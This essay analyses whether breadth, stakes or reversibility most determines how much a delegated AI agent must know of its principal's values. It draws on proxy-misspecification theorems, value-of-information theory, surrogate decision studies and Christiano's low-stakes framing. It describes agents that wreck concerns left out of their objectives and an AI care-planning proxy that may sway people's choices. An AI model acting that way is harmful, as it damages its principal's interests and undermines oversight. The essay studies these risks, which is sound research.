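The loss in this example is limited. A sum of squares increases with an attribute only when that attribute is above zero, so the example fits the model's assumptions only if no attribute can go negative. With a floor of zero, the designer still ends up with 14.14. The harm in Theorem 2 can be unlimited only if some concern can get much worse than absent, which fairly describes health but not hotel décor.

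If the proxy includes J of the four attributes, the system's final state is worth 10√J to the designer: 10 with one attribute, 14.14 with two, 17.32 with three, and 20 with all four. Omitting just one attribute leaves the designer slightly worse off than at the illustrative start. If the designer had cared about twelve attributes of this kind, omitting one would have lost them about 4% of the attainable total, compared with 13% when there are four. With a longer list of concerns, the agent has more that it could miss, but each omission may matter less if every concern has a floor.

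### Early gains and late losses

An agent told to cut a household's bills will start by cancelling the gym membership nobody uses. Given enough time, it will cut the heating. Its instructions omit warmth from the start, but the omission does harm only once the agent has run out of better ways to save money.

Breadth and horizon therefore interact, because a gap in scope that a principal could safely ignore in a short task can become harmful in a long one. But a long running time isn't harmful by itself in this model. A recommender that stayed at (5, 5, 5, 5) could run for a century without harm, while one that optimised quickly could reach the bad end of the path in an afternoon. A long run is also safe for an agent with all four attributes in its objective, because its final state is the best one.

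A trial run is also poor evidence that an agent knows enough, because an incomplete proxy and a complete one lead in much the same direction at first. A principal who sees real improvement early on therefore can't conclude that the proxy is sound.

### Concerns that the agent leaves alone

The model doesn't require an agent to know everything its principal cares about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Proposition 2 concerns an agent that somehow keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly where it started. If the proxy values the mentioned attributes as the principal would with the others fixed at those levels, every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. The agent doesn't need to know how much the principal values the unmentioned attributes, so breadth counts only the concerns that the agent's actions affect.

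The proxy in Proposition 2 is the principal's own utility function with the unmentioned attributes held at their current levels, so when concerns interact, the right proxy can change as those levels change. Even though an agent that books the journey for the family with the carsick daughter never affects her health, it still needs the right price for an hour's driving, which is £60 today and £10 next week. It doesn't have to know how the family values her health, but somebody has to give it the price that fits her current condition.

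An agent that leaves things alone can also miss out on gains. At the illustrative starting point the whole budget is in use, so with C and D fixed at 6.78 each, the system can't raise A and B above their current 2 each. The total stays at 17.56, and the designer forgoes the rise to 20. In this case the entire gain would come from trading between concerns, and an agent can't do that well without knowing how the principal weighs them.

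The agent also has to know which attributes it is leaving unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it is difficult to require an agent to avoid affecting a large, unknown set of attributes. They expect this to remain difficult even for methods that try to limit side effects by restricting changes to the world in general.

### Changing the proxy along the way

The other remedy in the model is to let the principal change the agent's objective, or switch the agent off, at regular intervals. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because an agent that can destroy resources might ruin an attribute that its objective omits for a tiny gain in one that it includes. The best guarantee against such an agent comes from switching it off immediately.

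So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add the assumption that the agent is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces diversity only when doing so increases revenue. They also assume that utility has diminishing returns (U is concave) and that each further increase in an attribute uses up more resources (C is convex). They then prove (Theorem 3) that if the proxy contains the J attributes with strictly the highest sensitivities at the current state, there is a region around that state in which any efficient gain in the proxy is also a gain for the principal. The proxy contains the attributes that matter most at the moment, so what the agent adds to them is worth more than what it takes from the others.

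The guarantee holds only within a local region because sensitivities change as the agent works, so the principal has to draw up a new list before the agent leaves that region. The principal can keep doing this until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, provided the agent moves slowly enough relative to the time between check-ins. In the four-attribute example, the designer would leave A and B in the proxy until the system approached (5, 5, 5, 5), then switch the system off.

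Combining both remedies works even better. At each check-in the principal names only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent trades one off against the other while holding the rest fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this converges on the best possible state. From the illustrative start, it takes two instructions. The principal first names A and C, which moves the system to (5, 2, 5, 6.78), worth 18.78, and then names B and D, which moves it to (5, 5, 5, 5), worth 20. The agent reaches this optimum while working with only two attributes at a time, whereas a fixed two-attribute proxy led to a state worth 14.14.

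This remedy moves the need for broad knowledge to the check-ins rather than removing it. At each one, somebody must observe all four attributes and work out which is most and which is least sensitive. In the model, the principal does this without effort or error. In the content example, it would mean regularly measuring a community's well-being, which the designer left out because it was hard to measure. The remedy works well for a principal who knows what she values and can see what is happening, but has trouble writing it all down in advance. It doesn't help with concerns she forgets or can't observe.

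### Do real preferences interact this much?

Theorem 2 works with a plain sum, but the counts of 77 and 4,094 apply only if concerns interact in people's minds. Panchal goes through a textbook case from Keeney and Raiffa in which they do. A fire department wants to value response times for three engines and two ladder trucks. The analyst asks, for example, what certain time for the first ladder would be as good as an even chance of one minute or five if the second ladder takes six minutes, and whether the answer changes if the second takes eight.

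In the resulting formula, each group of vehicles has a score that runs from 0 for an instant response to −1 for the slowest:

value = 0.24 × ladders + 0.16 × engines − 0.6 × ladders × engines

When engines and ladders are both as slow as possible, the value is −1, and 0.6 of that comes from the interaction. Either delay is bad alone, but both together are much worse because a crew that has arrived can partly make up for one that hasn't. A weighted sum has no interaction term, so it would badly misjudge this case.

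Even so, the analyst needed at most ten weights, rather than the 30 in a full multilinear model of five attributes. The department's preferences allowed the ladders and the engines to be treated as separate groups, with two weights for the ladders, at most six for the engines, and two to join the groups. Concerns can therefore interact strongly without each one interacting separately with every combination of the others.

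Keeney shows that this sort of grouping can greatly reduce the number of weights to assess. He imagines a table of attributes, with a column for each time period and a row for each feature, such as cost or pollution. Three features over twelve months make 36 attributes, for which the multilinear form has about 69 billion free weights. But if each row and each column is utility independent of everything outside it, his theorem on overlapping groups implies that the whole table takes the additive or multiplicative form, which has at most 36 free weights. In general, he says, the more independence an analyst can identify, the easier the assessment.

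Approximation further reduces how much an agent must know about its principal's values. In *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*, the 1971 paper that introduced utility independence, Keeney discussed using these simpler forms even where their assumptions don't strictly hold. An agent also doesn't need exact weights to choose well, as the prenatal testing system's short interviews showed.

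The counts are best read as an upper limit on how much there is to know about a principal whose preferences fit a given form. They grow with breadth under every form, but they grow explosively only when the preferences cannot be grouped at all, and neither Keeney nor Panchal gives an example of a person with such preferences.

### How few numbers tell people apart

Recent work on language models suggests that an agent may need to learn even fewer things about a particular person. Developers train these models partly with a *reward model* that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. A standard reward model uses one set of preferences for everyone. Several groups have instead modelled each person's preferences as a weighted sum of a few shared *base functions*, which a neural network learns from many people's choices. An agent then has to learn only a new person's weights.

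In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) found that adding base functions beyond six brought diminishing returns. They also found that 10 to 20 well-chosen questions were enough to estimate a new person's weights on these functions. In a trial with 28 volunteers, their system learned from 15 choices by each person, and the volunteers then preferred its answers to GPT-4o's 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

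If six numbers per person are enough, it is because most of the thousands of numbers describe what people have in common. A base function can be as complicated as the network that computes it and can contain any number of interactions, which the system learns once, from everybody, and reuses for each new person. An agent with a good general understanding of people can therefore handle a broad task after learning rather little about its own principal. That general understanding is still value knowledge, but the principal doesn't have to supply it.

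Six may not be the right number, however. Shenfeld and colleagues tested different numbers of base functions on data that came largely from language models playing human users. The test also allowed only 40 answers per person, which makes extra weights hard to estimate even if they exist. The base functions for the volunteers came from simulated users, which the researchers had built from seven attributes, such as a preference for long or short answers.

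*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) also used simulated people, each of whom liked or disliked 13 features of a text. Its method adapted well to a new person after 30 examples. The method handled varied tastes best when it learned at least 32 features of its own, more than twice the true number. The number of features a model learns is therefore not a reliable count of the concerns behind people's choices.

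Results with real people are weaker. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) predicted artificial users' choices with 93% to 96% accuracy, but those users were built by mixing ten existing reward models, so they fit the method's assumptions by construction. For new participants in PRISM, a collection of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, accuracy was 71%, compared with 61% for a single model of everyone. For new raters of summaries of Reddit posts, it was about 67%, compared with 64%. Guessing would score 50%. Some of the remaining error must be noise, since people don't always choose consistently, but some could come from concerns that the base functions lack. With fewer than four examples from each PRISM participant, the method had little chance of finding anything unusual about them.

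The small number of dimensions is also partly an assumption. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) explicitly models a person's preferences as lying on a low-dimensional surface within a larger space of possible preferences, and Shenfeld, Barreto, Bose and their colleagues make a similar assumption by using weighted sums.

Some dimensions of people's values may also be missing from preference data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 15,000 people in five countries with 21 leading language models. The people differed widely in the values they wanted answers to express, on broad dimensions such as traditional versus secular. The models' answers all leaned towards secular values and self-expression. If every answer is secular, people's choices between them can't show how much they value tradition, and a reward model trained on those choices can't learn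 it.

Independent evidence suggests that a few dimensions can describe people's preferences within a single narrow subject. The Moral Machine experiment asked people whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fitted a mixture of rankings to the human answers and found that two rankings accounted for 85% of the comparisons. One, which favours the vulnerable, accounted for 59%, and the other, which favours people of high status, for 26%.

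A broad task spans several subjects. *From Weights to Words* (2026) used a language model to find the dimensions of people's preferences in four domains, and it needed a separate list for each. The lists for wines and chatbot answers each have 15 dimensions, though the matching totals look more like a design choice than a finding. Lists for other domains include financial prudence and social harmony, which wouldn't help an agent choose a wine. Some dimensions probably carry over, since a person who is careful with money may be careful in several domains. But none of these studies measures how quickly the total number of dimensions grows as an agent moves from one area of life to the next, which is the measurement most needed to support the case for breadth.

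They also measure tastes that many people share to different degrees, but much of what a weekend planner has to know is specific to the family. An agent that had arranged weekends for a million families would know well how families trade money against comfort and could place this family on that scale after a few questions, but it still wouldn't know which two of their friends have stopped speaking to each other.

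## The case that stakes matter most

The case for stakes is that knowing something about a principal's values helps an agent only if it can prevent a mistake, so the knowledge matters more when the mistake would be more serious. For example, an agent planning time with friends may not need to ask which of them have fallen out if a wrong guess would lead to an awkward half-hour at a barbecue, but it probably should ask before booking them a shared cottage for a week.

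### The rule for when to ask

Suppose an agent has settled on an action and has a probability q of being wrong about what its principal wants. A mistake costs the principal S, and a question costs her c in time and irritation. If the agent acts now, she loses qS on average. If it asks and she answers correctly, she loses only c. The agent should therefore ask when

qS > c

For the question about recycled paper, qS was about 17p.

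The rule assumes that the answer removes all doubt. If the agent would still be wrong with probability q′ after asking, the question is worth (q − q′)S. An answer that leaves the agent just as likely to be wrong is therefore worth nothing, however high the stakes.

Ronald Howard, an engineer at Stanford, set out the general principle in *Information Value Theory*, a 1966 paper reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* also cites earlier work by Schlaifer (1959) and Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961). Howard objected to attempts to apply Claude Shannon's information theory, which measures information by probabilities alone, to problems outside communication. If losing everything on the stock market is as probable as having whale steak for supper, both events carry the same information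 by Shannon's measure, although most people would pay far more for a warning about the first.

Howard instead imagined a clairvoyant who reveals an uncertain quantity before the decision. The value of this information is the expected profit with it minus the expected profit without it. No survey or expert can do better than a clairvoyant, so no real inquiry is worth more than this. In the rule for asking, qS is the highest fee worth paying the clairvoyant.

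Howard's example shows that stakes alone don't determine how much a piece of information is worth. A company is bidding for a contract. Its costs could be anything from 0 to 1 and the lowest rival bid anything from 0 to 2, with all values equally likely. Its best bid is 1.25, for an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its costs before bidding would add 1/96, while knowing the rival bid would add 27/96. The contract is the same in both cases, and the range of possible rival bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs. But knowing the rival bid is much more useful, because the company can then bid just low enough to win.

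Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied this kind of reasoning to software that has to guess what its user wants. His test case was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a user opened and estimated the probability p that she wanted to look at her calendar or schedule something. The program could act, ask her, or do nothing. Horvitz assigned a utility to each combination of what the program did and what the user wanted, and the program chose the response with the highest expected utility. This produced two thresholds for p, and LookOut did nothing below the lower one, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one.

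In a simplified version, asking a question always causes a loss of c, an unwanted action causes a loss of S, and failing to help when the user wanted help causes a loss of M. The lower threshold is then c/M and the upper one is 1 − c/S. The upper threshold matches the earlier rule for asking, since 1 − p is the chance that the action is unwanted. With c = 1, M = 20 and S = 100, the program should ask whenever p is between 5% and 99%. If S rises to 100,000, the lower threshold stays at 5% and the upper one rises to 99.999%.

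The harm a mistake does depends on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more harmful when the user is concentrating on something else and less harmful when she has a large screen, so the same estimate of p can justify acting at one moment and not at another. Horvitz also recommends "doing less" but doing it correctly. When LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the user the whole week. An agent that doesn't know enough for one action can sometimes choose another with less at stake.

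### How much surer the agent must be

With c = 1, an agent can act with a 1% chance of error if S is 100, but with no more than a 0.001% chance if S is 100,000. The second case requires much more confidence, but how much more the agent has to learn depends on how quickly evidence accumulates. The calculations below are illustrative.

Suppose the agent starts with no idea which of two options its principal prefers and collects independent signals, such as old purchases and remarks in emails, each of which is right 80% of the time. Each signal for an option multiplies the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each signal against it divides them by 4. When the signals for one option outnumber those against it by n, the chance that the agent is wrong is 1/(1 + 4ⁿ). A lead of four signals cuts this chance to about 0.4%, enough for S = 100, and a lead of nine cuts it to about 0.0004%, enough for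 S = 100,000. Since some signals will disagree, the agent needs about seven signals on average to reach a lead of four and fifteen to reach a lead of nine, so a thousandfold rise in stakes roughly doubles the evidence it needs.

The precision the agent needs grows just as slowly under similar assumptions. Suppose the agent has to set an amount, such as how much of someone's savings to keep in cash, and the loss is S times the square of its error, measured as a fraction of the possible range. Each yes-or-no question it asks halves the range that remains. The agent needs three questions to bring the largest possible loss below the loss from asking one question when S is 100, and eight when S is 100,000.

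Much here depends on the assumption that signals are independent. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance that they all mislead together, perhaps because they come from an account that the principal's husband also uses. More signals from that account can't bring the chance of error much below 0.5%. At S = 100,000 the expected loss stays near 500, compared with a loss of 1 from asking her. When stakes are high, evidence from a different source is therefore more useful than more evidence of the same kind, and the best source is usually the principal.

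### How many concerns become worth asking about

Several signals can also mislead an agent at once because they all bear on the wrong concern. An agent might be almost certain which house its principal would find more comfortable without having considered that she wants to live near her sister. When the stakes are high enough, the agent needs to cover the range of concerns the decision affects, as well as be confident in its conclusions.

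Suppose the principal loses S × wₖ on average if the agent ignores her k-th most important concern, where S is the stakes and wₖ is the concern's weight, and loses c if the agent asks about it. The concern is worth asking about if S × wₖ is at least c. If each concern has half the weight of the one before (wₖ = 1/2ᵏ), six concerns are worth asking about at S = 100c and nine at S = 1,000c. If the weights fall more slowly (wₖ = 1/k), the numbers are 100 and 1,000.

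| Stakes (S ÷ c) | Tolerable chance of error | Net agreeing signals | Concerns worth asking about, weight 1/2ᵏ | Concerns worth asking about, weight 1/k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 100 | 1% | 4 | 6 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5 | 9 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 7 | 13 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.001% | 9 | 16 | 100,000 |

(S sets the scale here and isn't the total at risk. With weights of 1/k, the first hundred concerns together are worth about 5.2 times S.)

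How much more an agent must know when stakes rise therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly importance falls from one of the principal's values to the next. Shenfeld and colleagues found diminishing returns beyond six base functions, which is weak evidence that it falls quickly, but they were modelling preferences among chatbot answers, where little is at stake.

This argument depends on breadth, because higher stakes make a concern worth asking about only if the action affects it. A concern the action doesn't affect has zero weight, and multiplying zero by a larger S still gives zero. That is why the agent choosing among three otherwise identical offers for a house has almost nothing to ask.

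For Howard's bidding company, knowing both its own costs and the rival bid is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of their separate values (1/96 and 27/96), because the company can then never lose money on a contract. If each fact cost 1.5/96 to learn, finding out its own costs would be worthwhile only once the company knew the rival bid, when doing so would add 2/96 instead of 1/96. An agent that decides separately whether to ask about each minor concern can likewise ask too little, because it can miss the value of knowing the answers together.

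### A narrow question with a life at stake

Medicine offers something close to a natural test of the case for stakes. When patients can no longer speak for themselves, someone else may have to decide whether they live, often by answering a yes-or-no question such as whether to attempt cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) if the heart stops. According to *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, at least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, and only about 5% of patients can make that decision themselves.

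If the patient left no written instructions, a relative usually acts as a *surrogate*. Under the *substituted judgment* standard, the surrogate must choose what the patient would have chosen. A delegated agent whose principal can't be reached is in much the same position.

Researchers measure how well surrogates do this by giving a patient and a surrogate the same hypothetical cases and asking the surrogate to predict, separately, what the patient will choose. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 such studies in 2006 and gave the results in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The studies covered 151 scenarios, 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 19,526 pairs of answers. More than 90% of the scenarios involved treatment needed to keep the patient alive. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates picked by the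 patient did no better than next of kin assigned by law, and those who had discussed treatment with the patient did no better than those who hadn't. Several studies found that doctors predicted less accurately than relatives.

A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reports similar results. The median agreement was 71%, and the middle half of the results lay between 64% and 75%. However, it includes two small studies from the 1990s in which talking did help. In one, of 50 patient-surrogate pairs, prior discussion of preferences was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy. In the other, of 60 pairs, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher predicted more accurately than those who hadn't.

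Even these figures may overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested 200 patient-surrogate pairs on treatments for stroke and found 76.5% agreement overall. In one scenario, where the choice was a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, surrogates were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so answering "yes" for every patient would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused. Across the study's scenarios, agreement beyond chance ranged from −0.02 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

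Shalowitz and colleagues tried replacing surrogates with a rule that used no information about the individual patient. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. Both figures exceed 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier. The rule may do well because such choices depend mostly on a few outcomes. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most seriously ill patients rated incontinence, dependence on a breathing or feeding tube, and needing care from others as no better than death.

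A spouse of forty years knows about far more of a person's concerns than the 1% rule covers, since the rule contains only one. That extra knowledge made no measurable difference in answering a yes-or-no question. Personal knowledge could still be useful, because the rule is wrong about everyone with unusual wishes. An agent most needs personal knowledge for these people, but in the stroke study relatives were poor at recognising them.

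Talking about the end of life may also make surrogates more confident without making them more accurate. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of how well older adults know their partners' wishes, cites research in which the only effect of discussion was that surrogates were less likely to answer that they didn't know. If an agent's estimate of q is too low, the rule for asking will lead it to ask too rarely, which does more harm when the stakes are higher.

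### The sliding-scale standard

Before a surrogate takes over, doctors must establish that the patient lacks *decision-making capacity*, the ability to make the choice for herself. Many doctors and courts use a sliding scale, as in the English judgment *Re T*: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." A patient might have enough capacity to choose between two similar antibiotics but not to refuse life support. The standard concerns the patient's own abilities, not someone else's knowledge of her values, but the debate about it is relevant here. People disagree about whether high stakes require more capacity or only greater certainty that the patient has enough.

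Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, reviewed 41 publications that take a position on this question. In 22 of them, the patient needs greater abilities as the risk rises. Another 12 keep the required abilities fixed but require stronger evidence that the patient has them, and 7 reject both views. The critics all objected to requiring greater abilities, and none to requiring stronger evidence. The claim that higher stakes require more certain knowledge is thus much less disputed than the claim that they require more knowledge.

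*Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study with hospital psychiatrists, describes a case in which little changed except the risk. An assessor had judged that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked the capacity to decide what to eat. A speech therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than people had thought, and a psychiatrist judged that she did have capacity. The woman's abilities needn't have changed at all. (The two judgments came from different people, so the case isn't a perfect experiment.)

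Five of the publications in Berens and Kim's review argue that risk seems to matter only because risky decisions tend to be more complicated. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults*, a guide for researchers, explains that someone may have the capacity to join a one-off interview study but not a randomised controlled trial. The trial is riskier, but it is also harder to understand, because the participant has to grasp that chance will decide which treatment she receives. For AI agents, stakes and breadth can be confused in the same way, since a high-stakes decision often affects more concerns than a low-stakes one.

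Critics most often object that a sliding scale is paternalistic and that it lets a patient be competent to accept a treatment but not to refuse it, which they find incoherent. The second objection may hold for doctors, but it doesn't apply to the rule for agents. An agent can know enough to take one option but not its alternative, because one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other. Horvitz's thresholds depend on this difference.

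### An AI proxy for resuscitation decisions

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026) tested how an AI system might do a surrogate's job. The researchers held four workshops on advance care planning, the process of setting out one's wishes before losing capacity. The 15 participants were aged 40 or over, and most had personal or family experience of life-limiting illness. Each participant trained a prototype called ACPAgent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

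Participants first chose the daily activities that mattered to them and their goals of care, such as avoiding suffering or not being a burden. They also rated, from 1 to 10, how they would balance a longer life against pain and against financial cost. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives who disagreed. In each, they decided whether to have CPR and gave a reason, and only then saw the agent's recommendation and reasoning. Their preferences and feedback from each round went into the agent's instructions for the next.

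Participants said they agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases, or 86.7%. But in nine of those cases they had first chosen the opposite, so the agent's recommendation matched their original choice in only 56 cases, or 75%. This is close to what relatives achieve. It is also barely better than ignoring the individual. Going by the choices that Sim and colleagues list, giving everyone the most common answer for each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75. (That comparison favours the common answer, which nobody could have known in advance.)

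The nine changes of mind are hard to interpret because the agent may have drawn out what people really wanted or talked them into something. One participant said it gave her words for what she was feeling. One man complained that it was "very agreeable", and if his view is typical, participants didn't think it was critical enough. If an agent can shift its principal's answer, her agreement afterwards is weak evidence that it knew her values, particularly if those values were settled before she saw the recommendation.

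Participants who disagreed with the agent said it had overlooked family emotions, the financial burden or realistic prospects of recovery. One widow chose CPR in most scenarios even though she knew it rarely works, because she wanted her children to know that they had tried. An agent that knew how she weighed pain against a longer life would still have predicted her choice wrongly. The question was narrow, but her answer depended partly on concern about her children's guilt, which neither of the 1-to-10 scales measured.

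### Wider knowledge or surer knowledge?

Under substituted judgment, a surrogate must answer one question correctly, which requires surer knowledge of the patient's values. Advance care planning increasingly requires wider knowledge too. Sim and colleagues describe a shift from signing documents to holding conversations that give surrogates a deeper understanding of a patient's values. Shalowitz and colleagues observe that no written directive can give clear instructions for every clinical situation, which is a reason for this shift. Because that reason concerns unforeseen events, it would apply to low-stakes decisions as well as high-stakes ones.

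It is also unclear how much of this wider knowledge a surrogate can acquire. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* concludes that surrogates did not predict patients' accounts of their own lives well enough either.

The participants who trained ACPAgent asked for both kinds of knowledge. Some wanted it to consider more about them, including their finances, frailty and stage of life. Another said her confidence would depend on how often, how deeply and how recently she had tested it. The evidence from relatives suggests that such testing is the better response to high stakes. The 1% rule shows that a predictor using a single concern can be as accurate as someone who has known the patient for years, and a direct question could have settled most of the cases it gets wrong while the patient was still able to answer. In the widow's case,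 a missing concern would change the answer, but asking her directly about CPR would have revealed her choice even to an agent that had never heard of her children.

A direct question is less useful when it omits details that could change the answer. One participant said she would agree to CPR assuming she would return to normal, but refuse it if she would end up on a tube in intensive care until she died. Her values were clear, but the agent's question didn't specify the outcome, which her answer depended on.

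Irreversibility complicates all of this evidence. Sim and colleagues include "high reversal costs" in their definition of a high-risk decision. The two possible mistakes about CPR also differ in how reversible they are. A patient dies if doctors withhold CPR she wanted, but if they give it against her wishes, they can still withdraw treatment later, although she may have suffered in the meantime. When doctors demand greater certainty before they let someone die, they may be responding to the size of the loss, to its permanence, or to what they could still learn by waiting. The surrogate studies can't separate these explanations because none includes a high-stakes decision that is easy to reverse, like the house sale with two weeks to withdraw.

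## The case that reversibility matters most

Reversibility arguably matters most because it determines how much an agent must know about its principal's values before it acts. If the principal can undo the agent's mistakes, the agent can learn her values from her corrections; otherwise it has to know them in advance. On this view, even a serious mistake does little harm if somebody reverses it the next day.

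### One clock and two dealers

Suppose an agent is clearing out a spare room and finds an old clock. A dealer offers £100 for it. The agent thinks there is a 25% chance that the clock is an heirloom worth £300 to its owner and a 75% chance that it is worth nothing to her. She is on holiday, and interrupting her with a question would be as bad as losing £10.

If the sale is final, the agent has three choices:

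- **Sell now.** This yields £100.
- **Keep the clock without asking.** This yields 0.25 × 300 = £75 on average.
- **Ask first, then sell or keep.** This yields 0.25 × 300 + 0.75 × 100 − 10 = £140 on average.

The agent should ask. But suppose a second dealer offers the same £100 and will return the clock for a £5 fee if the owner objects. Selling to this dealer has an expected value of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × (300 − 5) = £148.75, which is better than asking first.

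Before selling to the first dealer, the agent must know whether the owner treasures the clock, but it can find this out after selling to the second. The stakes are the same, because an owner who treasures the clock loses £200 in both cases before any correction. Knowing in advance is worth £50 when the sale is final (a 25% chance of preventing a £200 loss) but only £1.25 when it isn't (a 25% chance of saving the £5 fee).

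Reversibility helps even more if the agent has never considered sentimental value. Such an agent wouldn't think to ask about it, so it would sell to the first dealer and lose the heirloom for good. If it sold to the second dealer instead, it would learn from the owner's complaint that the sale was a mistake and that sentimental value matters, and the sale could still be undone.

However, if the chance that she notices and reacts before the dealer resells the clock is below about 82%, asking first is again the better choice. The fee matters too, but less, since it could rise to £40 before the agent should ask first.

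An agent can also pay for reversibility. *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, a 2018 paper by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes a precautionary principle based on paying a premium to stay flexible while new information arrives. If the second dealer offered only £90, the agent would still do slightly better by selling to him (£141.25) than by asking first and then selling to the dealer who pays £100 (£140).

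### Option value

Economists developed the general form of this argument while studying whether to preserve forests and wilderness. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, independently introduced the idea now called *option value* or *quasi-option value*. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk. An agent that sells the clock because its average value to the owner is only £75 makes the same mistake.

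Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. A planner decides whether to develop a piece of land now or leave it until a second period. Development is permanent, and the planner learns its true benefits at the start of the second period. Let B(0) be the second-period benefit if the land is still wild and B(1) the benefit if it is developed. The option value of leaving it alone is:

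option value = E[max{B(0), B(1)}] − max{E[B(0)], E[B(1)]}

The first term is the average result if the planner learns the truth and then chooses. The second is the result if the planner commits to the choice that looks better on average. The difference is never negative, because a planner who learns something can ignore it. For the clock, the first term is 0.25 × 300 + 0.75 × 100 = £150 and the second is £100, so the option value is £50 before subtracting the cost of asking.

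According to the OECD, which advises governments on economic policy, option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If nobody will ever be able to reach the clock's owner, the agent still doesn't know her wishes but can't learn them by waiting, so selling the clock for £100 is better than keeping it when it is worth £75 on average.

A positive option value doesn't always justify waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, criticised the economist A. Myrick Freeman for confusing option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. If the chance that the clock is an heirloom were 2% instead of 25%, the option value would be £4, less than the £10 cost of asking. The agent should then sell the clock without asking its owner, even though the sale can't be reversed.

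Fisher and Hanemann also distinguish between two ways of learning. In *independent learning*, information arrives without the irreversible act, as when biologists study the medicinal value of a forest's plants before anyone fells the trees. In *dependent learning*, only the act provides the information, as when an oil company has to drill to find out whether there is oil. Dependent learning strengthens the case for going ahead, because the usual reason for delay can disappear if only an irreversible commitment produces new information. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* reaches a similar conclusion, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example.

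A delegated agent will usually be in the first situation, because it can ask. But some people recognise what they like only when they see it. If an agent commissions a mural for someone who can't describe her taste, asking her questions in advance may teach it very little. It could have the artist paint one panel first, since a small irreversible act may teach it enough before it attempts the large one. Fisher and Hanemann raise a related point about how much development is necessary to get the information. Partial steps also complicate the theory. Hanemann (1989) found in *Information and the concept of option value* that some conclusions need modifying when the choice isn't all or nothing.

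### Thousands of decisions and prompt corrections

Paul Christiano applies similar reasoning to an AI system that makes a long series of decisions. He calls a situation low-stakes if no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

His formal definition has four parts:

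1. The system receives a sequence of inputs, x[1] to x[T], and produces an output for each, y[1] to y[T].
2. U[t](y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and then acts as people want at every later step.
3. ρ is an upper limit on how much U[t] can differ between any two outputs.
4. k is the delay before corrections take effect. Developers can train the system on everything up to step t before it makes the decision at step t + k.

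An aligned system is one that always acts as people want. The goal is for total utility to fall short of such a system's by at most a constant times ρk√T.

This definition combines stakes, reversibility and speed of correction, which this report treats separately. ρ covers both stakes and reversibility, because U[t] assumes that the system behaves well after its mistake, which includes repairing the damage. If the clock's owner treasures it, a final sale changes U[t] by £200, while a sale to the dealer who returns goods changes it by £5. The speed of correction is k, and ρk is the damage that the system can do before retraining corrects it.

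If every decision went as badly as possible, the total loss would be ρT. Christiano's limit is a fraction k/√T of that loss, ignoring the constant. With 10,000 decisions and retraining after each one, the limit is 1% of the worst case. If retraining takes effect only after 100 decisions, the limit is 100% and guarantees nothing. It also guarantees nothing for a single decision, because there are no later decisions for the system to improve.

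A decision can be irreversible and still be low-stakes. A firm that clears houses might sell 10,000 objects, and if one wrong sale makes little difference to the total, its agent can learn from complaints even though every sale is final. Someone selling a single clock has no other sales to offset a mistake.

Christiano's argument that corrections are enough starts from the *regret*, the difference between the utility of an aligned system and the utility people actually get. He divides it into one term for each decision:

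regret = Σ (U[t](aligned output) − U[t](actual output))

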